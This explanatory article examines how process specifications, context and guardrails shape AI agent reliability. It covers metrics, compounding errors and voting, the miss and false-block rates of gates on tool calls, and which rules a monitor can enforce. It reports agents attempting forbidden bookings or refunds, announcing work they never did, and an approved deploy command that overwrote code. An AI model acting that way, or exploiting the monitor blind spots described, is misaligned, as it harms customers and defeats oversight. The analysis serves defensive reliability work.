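# How Models, Process Specifications, Context and Guardrails Determine the Reliability of AI Agents

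## What an agent is and what its reliability depends on

An AI agent is a large language model that acts through software tools. A language model on its own can only produce text, but tools let an agent look up a record, change a booking, send an email or run code. The agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

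How well an agent works depends on its model and on the process specification, context and guardrails that people have built around the model. The process specification states the steps, conditions and limits for the agent's task. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses its next step. Guardrails are checks or limits that can stop, change or hold back what the agent is about to say or do. A fault in the model or in any of these three parts can lead to the same mistake.

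### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) places a simple cycle "at the heart of every AI agent". Reid and colleagues reduce the cycle to repeated planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without it as an agent. The harness is the software that runs the cycle. It builds the model's context, carries out the model's tool calls and determines when to retry or stop. Some writers, including Reid and colleagues, call the parts that add tools and memory the scaffold, but "harness" in its wider sense covers those parts too.

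A standard example in research is the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a set of tools and a written policy. Under its policy, a customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers can still cancel business tickets, but they can cancel economy tickets only if they have travel insurance and a reason it covers, which means health or weather.

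Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance. Her plans have changed, and she asks the airline's agent to cancel the booking and refund her. The right answer is no. The loop runs like this:

1. The harness puts together the policy, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool. Here it sends a message asking for her user ID and reservation number, which the policy requires.
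3. With those in hand, the model calls the lookup tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context: economy, booked three days ago, no insurance.
4. The model chooses again, now with the record in view. It should refuse. If it calls the cancellation tool instead, the harness runs that as well, and the refund goes to her original payment method within five to seven business days.
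5. The cycle continues until the model returns a message with no tool call in it, which is the stopping rule in Anthropic's agent software. The customer's next message starts it again.

Anthropic estimates that a quick question may need two or three passes and a complex coding job dozens of tool calls. In the airline example, the outcome depends on step 4 because the tool will not catch a mistake. Yao and colleagues built some rules into their tools, which reject, for example, a payment method missing from the customer's profile. They left out the cancellation rules, and the policy text includes a warning that the agent must check these itself.

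### Four routes to the same wrong refund

The model may have the right rule and the right record in its context and still misapply them, perhaps by taking the customer's word that she is insured. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) tested three models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One of them, Mistral Large 3, offered compensation in two of four trials after accepting a customer's false claim to gold membership. Models also differ in how much they gain from written rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the weaker model had hardly been using the rules. Those two models are long out of date, but the much newer GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes to bookings when Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested it on the airline tasks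 in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

A process specification can fail even when the model follows it exactly. The airline's policy lets any customer move to a higher cabin by paying the difference in fare, and it always allows business tickets to be cancelled. If a customer upgrades to business and then cancels, the policy doesn't make clear whether "business flight" refers to the ticket as she bought it or as it now stands. This is one of 15 gaps that Cao found in the airline's rules. If the airline meant the ticket as she bought it, the agent has paid a refund that the airline didn't intend but that no clause clearly ruled out. Cao's trials did not test this gap, but GPT-5 interpreted a related one inconsistently. Given the same task and the same text, it treated the list of conditions in one trial as a limit on cancelling and in another as a limit on cancelling for a refund.

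Context is a third possible source of error. It includes much more than the user's message. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) counts instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, memory, earlier turns and tool results as context, and stresses that an agent's context changes at every step. In a long conversation, for example, the harness may replace the early part with a summary that keeps the customer's remark that she is covered but drops the record showing that she isn't. Or a search tool may return last year's more generous policy. In either case, the model can reason correctly from what it has and still send the money.

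A missing guardrail lets a bad decision take effect, though it does not cause the decision. Reddy and colleagues describe how a cancellation tool like the airline's may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. The airline could add a check that runs before the tool, but that check could also fail, either by accepting a forbidden action (a miss) or by refusing a permitted one (a false block). Reddy and colleagues built their own checks to let a call through whenever the checking code crashes. This protects customers from accidental refusals but occasionally results in a miss.

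In all these cases the airline pays a refund it did not intend to pay, so the refund alone does not show what needs fixing. A better model would help in the first case but not in the one involving last year's policy. One factor can also compensate for another. Cao found two gaps in the rules of τ²-bench's online shop, where the tools reject a second change to an order, and neither gap affected any of the 114 shop tasks. In the airline, gaps affected seven of 50 tasks. But the shop's rules are also simpler, and comparing the two businesses cannot separate the effect of simple rules from that of strict tools.

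### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can act at five points in or around the loop:

- On the input, it examines a customer's message or a retrieved document before the model reads it, and can remove an instruction that someone has planted there.
- On the proposed tool call, it compares the call with the rules and the booking record before the tool runs, and allows or blocks it; a guardrail in this position is a gate.
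- On the output, it screens the agent's reply before the customer sees it, and can hold back a promise that the policy does not support.
- In permissions, it fixes beforehand which tools and data the agent can reach, so that an agent without a cancellation tool cannot cancel anything.
- At a human approval, it holds the action until a member of staff accepts or rejects it.

A guardrail's position determines which harm it can prevent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) separates guardrails that govern text from those that govern tool calls. In the case of the wrong refund, an output check sees the sentence confirming the refund only after the cancellation has gone through. A gate on the tool call would have stopped the cancellation, whether the model had misapplied the rule or lost the record, provided that the gate took its facts from the booking database and not from the conversation. The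 same gate cannot stop an agent that only promises a refund in writing, and it cannot prevent the upgrade trick until someone at the airline defines "business flight".

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right, so it doesn't measure how predictable the agent's failures are. Suppose two airline agents both handle 90% of requests correctly. The first is easy to deploy because it always fails on one kind of request and never on any other, so the airline can send that kind to its staff. The second is harder to deploy because it fails on one in ten requests of every kind, and nobody can predict which.

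*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws its account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. It divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent reaches the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it gets the same request again. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change slightly, such as when a tool times out, a database changes its date format or a customer rewords a request. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right, and it should be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks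 a constraint and how serious the consequences are. The scheme doesn't cover deliberate attacks. In the paper's tests of 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

Their measure of outcome consistency starts from variance. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the result of one attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure) has variance p(1 − p). The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

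1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this is 0.8², or 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues estimate p from five attempts at each task and average over tasks. With so few attempts, the result is somewhat too high on average. If the true p is 0.9, its expected value is 0.71 rather than 0.64.

A second measure, pass^k, from Yao and colleagues, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability p, it is pᵏ, so at p = 0.9 and k = 5 it is about 0.59. The estimate from n trials with c successes is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the trials. With four successes in five trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10. By contrast, pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which at p = 0.9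 and k = 5 is 0.99999. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests and keep a version that passes, but not an airline whose agent gets one attempt per customer.

| Chance of success on one attempt (p) | Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | pass^5, p⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.00001 |

The last row shows how the two measures differ. An agent that fails nine times in ten has the same outcome consistency as one that succeeds nine times in ten, because outcome consistency measures only how alike the results are, whether they are successes or failures. The pass^k measure counts only repeated success, so it combines consistency with accuracy.

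Comparing pass^k with plain accuracy also gives a hint about how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in Yao and colleagues' tests, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the model must have solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, and so would not need separate measures. But two agents with 90% accuracy, like the airline agents above, can still differ in how dependable they are.

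Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the plain average of its consistency, robustness and predictability scores. They report safety separately, and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, because the worst harms are rare and an average hides rare events. The safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their mean severity. A language model grades the severity of each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves well in 99 tasks out of 100 and does something catastrophic in the other has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The safety score is also an average, so it can still hide rare events. One catastrophe in 100 tasks lowers it as much as four violations of the lowest severity.

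### Hallucinations, other errors and silent failures

A hallucination is a statement, identifier or report of completed work that the model produces without support in its evidence. The airline's agent hallucinates if it quotes a refund rule that isn't in its context, looks up a reservation number that neither the customer nor any tool supplied, or announces a cancellation it never carried out. Invented identifiers used to be common. In Yao and colleagues' shop tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 tool calls per task with a nonexistent ID, and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.08.

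If the agent has the insurance record in its context but misapplies the rule, it has made a reasoning error, not a hallucination. Acting on last year's policy is not a hallucination either. These errors can be hard to distinguish from the outside. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. If nothing in the chatbot's context supported that answer, it hallucinated. If someone had loaded an outdated page, the fault lay in the context, and a different model might well have given the same answer.

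A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error, so neither the agent nor its operator is warned. Silent failures are distinct from hallucinations. If an agent looks up an invented reservation number, the tool usually reports that no such reservation exists, and the agent can try again. The wrong refund involves no invented information, but the tool accepts the call, the customer gets a confirmation, and the log looks like that of a good run. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on the airline tasks were silent, with a wrong final database and no tool error. Rerunning the agent doesn't solve this in live use, because nothing marks the runs that need repeating.

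Whether a mistake is silent depends on the tools as much as on the model. The same forbidden cancellation produces a visible error if the tool, or a gate in front of it, checks the rule and rejects the call.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory gives exact answers under stated assumptions. For example, the chance that k attempts all succeed is p^k if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. Finding out whether an airline's real conversations meet those assumptions requires observation.

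Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes because a researcher can change one factor and hold the others constant. Bousetouane kept the model fixed and varied the context, while Reddy and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without gates. But the setting is artificial, as a language model often plays the customer and an answer key defines success. The key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Even when the key is right, the number of violations can depend on how a researcher reads a rule. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's changes to bookings broke the airline's policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause that requires the customer's confirmation.

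Surveys and operating records cover real work and show which models, checks and approvals organisations rely on. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a company that invests in guardrails probably also differs in other ways from companies that don't. They also depend on what operators noticed, so they tend to miss silent failures.

Incident reports can show that a harm is possible, and good ones explain how it happened, but they cannot show how often it happens because people don't file reports on conversations that go well.

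## How errors add up over many steps, and what a check changes

An agent that needs several steps to finish a task has several chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task needs n correct steps in a row, the chance of finishing it correctly is

pⁿ.

A 20-step task then succeeds 82% of the time at p = 99%, but only 36% of the time at p = 95%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can finish with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at p = 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once step accuracy is high, small gains therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

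The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, all steps are equally difficult, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents break all three assumptions, so a low success rate on long tasks doesn't confirm the formula. *Less Is More* (2026) compared chatbot designs for analysing program code. An agent that took 4.8 steps on average got 25.0% of its results right, while another design using the same model got 58.3% right. The paper suggests compounding errors as an explanation, since even 90% accuracy per step would give only about 59%, but cautions that its experiment did not isolate them. Multiplication alone would produce 25% only if each step were about 75% accurate. The agent also got stuck in loops, calling tools without getting closer to an answer.

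### Where the assumptions fail

It is hard to test from success rates alone whether all steps are equally difficult. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so that doubling the task's length squares the success rate. This fitted data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reasonably well. Ord gave up the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis found that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

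But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If half of an agent's tasks have steps that succeed 99% of the time and the other half have steps that succeed 90% of the time, average success is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20. The 20-step rate is well above the 39% obtained by squaring the 10-step rate, although the failure rate per step is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

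Zhao also compared the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small sums in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a later experiment, most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more answers. Step accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overstate step accuracy on long ones.

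Errors in earlier steps can also make errors in later steps more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not. This effect makes it harder to rescue a run that has already gone wrong, but it can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run has no errors in its record.

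### A check and one retry

Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong steps and gives the agent one more attempt at each step it catches. At p = 95%:

1. The agent gets 95% of steps right the first time.
2. Of the 5% it gets wrong, the check catches four-fifths, or 4% of all steps.
3. The retry succeeds 95% of the time, which rescues 3.8% of all steps.

The step success rate rises to 98.8%, and the 20-step rate to about 79%. The other 1.2% of steps still fail, 1.0 points because the check missed an error and 0.2 points because the retry failed. Better detection would therefore help much more than additional retries.

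A check's false alarms also change the result. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well language models detect flawed reasoning. The models caught between 31% and 79% of omissions, depending on the prompt, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning. A prompt that raised detection to 90% also raised false alarms to 50%. The last two rows of the table apply a 20% false-alarm rate to the example.

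| Check, with p = 95% | Step success | 20-step success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Catches 80%, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 80%, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 81% |
| Catches 95%, one retry | 99.5% | 91% |
| Catches 80%, 20% false alarms, accepts any retry | 97.9% | 65% |
| Catches 80%, 20% false alarms, stops the task if it flags the retry too | 93.5% | 26% |

In the last row, the check reduces the share of tasks finished with an error from 64% to about 8%. But the agent also stops on 66% of tasks, and it finishes fewer correctly than it would without the check. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a stopped task does compared with a wrong one.

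### Voting over a million steps

The retry arithmetic assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If that holds, an agent can compare several attempts instead of using a separate checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

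The system gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and their errors tended to be correlated. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

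If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 99.9%, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting, but about 99.9% with a required lead of k = 3 votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the 20-step example at p = 95%, a three-vote lead would raise the chance of success from 36% to 99.7%, but each step would need at least three model calls.

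Voting works only if the model's errors are scattered across moves. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the model less likely to get such moves right. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, requiring a three-vote lead selects it only 23% of the time. With voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 12 pieces on each side, which takes only 168 moves, in 16% of runs. Having it look several moves ahead when its votes disagreed raised this to 56%.

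The method therefore suits tasks that someone can divide in advance into small steps, where each step needs little context and has one answer that the system can compare exactly. The right answer must also be the model's most likely one at every step. Towers of Hanoi meets all these conditions, though a short program can solve it too. Applying the airline's cancellation policy doesn't meet them. If the policy leaves "business flight" undefined, more votes will only show which reading the model gives most often.

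### Total distortion in a chain of tool calls

Not every task fails at the first mistake. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much error builds up instead of whether a run is flawless. It scores each response from 0 to 1 for distortion, which combines missing or wrong facts with distance in meaning from the correct answer, and adds up the scores over T tool calls. Each call adds at most 1, so the total can't grow faster than linearly.

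Their theorem limits how far a single run can stray above the expected total. It assumes that the influence of a response shrinks by a factor β with each later step. If each response can feed into B later queries, βB must be below 1. A new response can then change the forecast of the final total by at most 1 + α/(1 − βB), where α, between 0 and 1, measures how sensitive later responses are to earlier ones. The successive forecasts form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one. A standard inequality for martingales implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, the total exceeds its expected value by less than

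(1 + α/(1 − βB)) × √(2T ln(1/η)).

This margin grows with the square root of the number of calls, so it becomes small relative to the total in long chains. The paper also recommends re-grounding (returning to an authoritative source) about every nine steps, because at the assumed decay of β = 0.7, influence falls below 5% after nine steps.

Fan and colleagues tested the theory on three small models. Over ten calls, average total distortion was 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, both within the limits they had calibrated from the data. The test is weak evidence that the theory holds for live agents, because the tools returned stored, fixed answers and the program that generated the queries had the fading influence built in. The theorem also rules out no possible total for chains this short, because even with α = 0 the 95% margin is 7.7, and 5.26 plus 7.7 exceeds the maximum possible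 total of 10.

The average number of errors can grow linearly with the number of steps while the chance of an error-free run shrinks multiplicatively. An agent with a 5% error rate per step makes one error on average in 20 steps and two in 40, but 64% of its 20-step runs contain at least one error. Bounded distortion may be good enough for a research summary, where a reader can tolerate a few small inaccuracies, but a single wrong step can make an agent issue a refund it shouldn't.

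### When harmful calls are rare

A gate that blocks harmful tool calls inspects mostly harmless ones, so its wrong blocks can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 calls are harmful, and the gate detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. It stops 90 of the 100 harmful calls but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its blocks are correct.

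Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a gate in its coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which reasons about the calls the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a general content-safety filter, caught 54% of the planted instructions in an agent security benchmark and had a false-block rate of 10%. The table applies all these rates to the same 10,000 calls.

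| Gate | Harmful calls stopped (of 100) | Harmless calls blocked (of 9,900) | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93 | 842 | 10% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 990 | 5% |

The second stage in Claude Code lets through about ten more harmful calls but avoids about 800 false blocks. A false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

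The rarer the harm, the more false alerts a detector raises for each true one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks occurred in 0.1% of runs, about one alert in 250 would be true.

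### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second check reduces misses to the extent that it catches harmful calls the first one misses. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful calls and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful calls get past both. If they miss the same calls, 10% still get past. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. A second check can also increase false blocks. If either check can block a call and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls independently, the 495 false blocks in the example become 965.

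Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides enough data to calculate how often a human check and an automated one miss the same dangerous commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers approved 910 of these commands and the automated gate allowed 116. Both missed 110, compared with about 100 expected if their misses were independent. The misses were only slightly correlated, but the human check caught just six of the commands the gate allowed because the testers approved most of the dangerous ones, so independence between checks helps little when one of them is weak.

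Two language models may share more of their errors than independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for grading. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent. Two independent judges that each err on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

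Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

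Two checks can also miss the same error because neither reads the information needed to catch it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer only when it had the source passages. If the airline's first check reads only the conversation, a gate that reads the booking record would therefore be a better second check than another model reading the conversation.

### Expected harm

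Counting errors treats a wrong seat and a deleted database alike. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its severity:

expected harm = probability × severity,

added up over all the harms that could occur. Suppose the airline's agent attempts a wrong refund in 2% of 1,000 requests, at $300 each. The expected loss is $6,000. A gate that stops 90% of these refunds lowers the probability and reduces the loss to $600. A $100 limit on automatic refunds lowers the severity and reduces it to $2,000. With both, it is $200.

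Detection lowers the probability of harm, while containment limits the damage. The difference matters most for rare disasters. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance per request of destroying data worth $10 million, the expected loss is $100 per request, far more than the $6 from wrong refunds. A check that catches 90% of such actions lowers this to $10, but any deletion it misses still costs $10 million. A backup that limits the damage to $50,000 lowers the expected loss to 50 cents and prevents the $10 million loss, if the agent can't delete the backup too.

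Severity is often harder to measure than probability. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. These grades rank harms, but multiplying them by probabilities would treat losing a company's entire source code as less than one and a half times as bad as losing some database rows. Calculating expected harm requires measuring severity in units that can be added, such as money or hours of lost work.

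## Which rules a guardrail can enforce, and the price of enforcing them

The gates in the last section all made mistakes, but for some rules a gate can be exact, stopping every violation without ever blocking a permitted action. *What Can Be Enforced?* works out mathematically which rules these are. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user under three rules:

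- It must never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must stay within a daily cap.
- Once the user has revoked its access, it must send nothing more.

A program can check the daily cap and the revocation rule from a record of what the assistant has done, but the personal-data rule requires a person or a model to judge whether an email contains personal data.

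### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

The theory began with ordinary software. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied execution monitors, mechanisms such as firewalls that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. A monitor can't look ahead or compare the current run with other runs the program might have produced.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. The revocation rule works the same way.

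To enforce the daily cap, the gate has to store slightly more data, a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a supplier $450 today. If it proposes another $100, the gate blocks the transfer because the total would reach $550. The gate counts only transfers that went through, so the total stays at $450 and a later transfer of $50 is still allowed.

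*What Can Be Enforced?* requires a gate in front of irreversible actions to let no violation through and to leave every run that follows the rule unchanged. Without the second requirement, a gate could prevent every violation of a safety property by blocking everything. The paper proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from its recorded state and any facts a trusted source supplies, whether the next action would break the rule.

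If a rule is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by tracking the record and refusing any action that would complete a violation. A refused action has no outside effect, so refusing it can't itself break the rule. To prove the other direction, suppose that a rule isn't a safety property. Then there is some forbidden run that, at every step, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. The gate can't block any step of this run without also blocking a permitted run that starts the same way, so it lets the whole forbidden run through.

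Software can also help check the rules themselves, for example by finding a rule that could never block anything. But if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and can test whether each is zero, its rules can imitate any computer program. No software can then determine, for every set of rules, whether a rule could ever block anything. Software can always determine this if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Caps and revocation fit within that restriction.

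### Why no gate can guarantee a confirmation

No gate can exactly enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The rule is not a safety property, because a violation never becomes certain. The assistant's next action could always be the confirmation. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may therefore stop a permitted run, in which the assistant would have sent the confirmation. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the assistant has broken the rule and the money has already gone.

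A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived. That works only for actions that a system can delay, whereas the gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* has to decide on each action when the agent proposes it. Letting the gate replace the payment doesn't help either, because an equivalent payment would raise the same problem and any other action would change a run that the rule permits.

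An operator can instead choose a similar rule that is a safety property. In Schneider's example, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still stop working altogether, so the customer isn't guaranteed to get anything. The same change to the payment rule would bar the assistant from doing anything else until it had confirmed.

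A deadline makes a violation visible at a finite point, but the gate may still be unable to prevent it. If the confirmation must come within ten actions, the gate can refuse any tenth action that isn't a confirmation. It can't enforce a limit of ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. The exact result for agents covers only rules about actions the gate can block.

### Misses, false blocks and the frontier between them

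For the personal-data rule, the gate needs a judge, usually a language model that reads an email and gives it a risk score. The gate blocks scores above some threshold. Suppose a judge gives only three scores, spread like this:

| Score | Forbidden emails | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

Blocking only high-scoring emails misses 30% of forbidden emails and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted ones. Blocking medium-scoring emails too cuts misses to 5% but raises false blocks to 20%. Blocking a random half of the medium-scoring emails, along with all the high-scoring ones, gives 17.5% misses and 12.5% false blocks. To miss nothing, the gate has to block every email. These points and the lines between them form the frontier, which gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

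No other use of the scores can do better, which follows from a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. The best rule first blocks emails with the score that is most over-represented among forbidden emails, then those with the next most over-represented score, and so on. Here a high score is 14 times as common among forbidden emails as among permitted ones, a medium score 1.7 times and a low score 0.06 times. Any other order does worse. For example, blocking high and low scores but not medium ones would miss 25% of forbidden emails and wrongly block 85% of permitted ones.

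A wrapper, such as retry logic or a second program that reads the same score, can only change how often the gate blocks at each of the three scores. The frontier already includes every such choice, so adding a wrapper doesn't move it. With this judge, no wrapper can get misses down to 5% with fewer than 20% false blocks.

A better judge can get more from the same email, because a three-level score discards most of what is in the text. But the text alone still limits how accurate any judge can be. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents at work act within their authority, presents each of its 142 tasks in two situations that call for different verdicts. In 140 of them, the initial text is identical in both situations, and only facts elsewhere in the system differ. A classifier that reads only the text and always gives the same verdict on the same input can therefore get both situations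 right in at most two tasks, or 1.4%. Guessing at random would raise the limit to 26%, and no amount of reasoning about the text would raise it further.

### What extra information can buy

To reduce both misses and false blocks, a gate must therefore use its information better or have better information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The command matched the user's request exactly, and Claude Code's gate allowed it, but the tool also overwrote a source file. A trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, revealed the lost code, and a gate that read a report of the trial run blocked the command.

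Anthropic improved the same gate mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Across two sets of synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were built to find the gate's weaknesses.

Some information can mislead a guardrail. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines a score that measures how far a tool call depends on outside text rather than on the user's request. If a user asks for a transfer to Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the transfer depends on outside text even though the user authorised it. In all 24 cases tested, moving a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the same permitted action look more like an attack. When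 the threshold was set so that no permitted action was flagged, the score missed 75% of unauthorised actions with one model computing it and 62.5% with another.

The theorem concerns the best possible rule, so even relevant information helps only if the judge uses it well. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, three versions of one model scored the risk of 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair were identical, but one followed an instruction from the user and the other an instruction from untrusted tool output. The 0.5-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. Counting ties as half, the 3-billion-parameter version ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 56% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so 97% of the time. Anthropic found that its gate did worse on dangerous actions when it also read the agent's own messages and the tool results, possibly because the agent's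 explanations influenced the gate's decisions.

### A guarantee that blocking everything can meet

An operator who has examples of past violations can choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the probability of missing a new one. Suppose a judge scores 100 emails that broke the personal-data rule, and the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next violation comes from the same source as those emails, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, which has a probability of 10/101, or 9.9%. This holds for any distribution of scores, regardless of how accurate the judge is.

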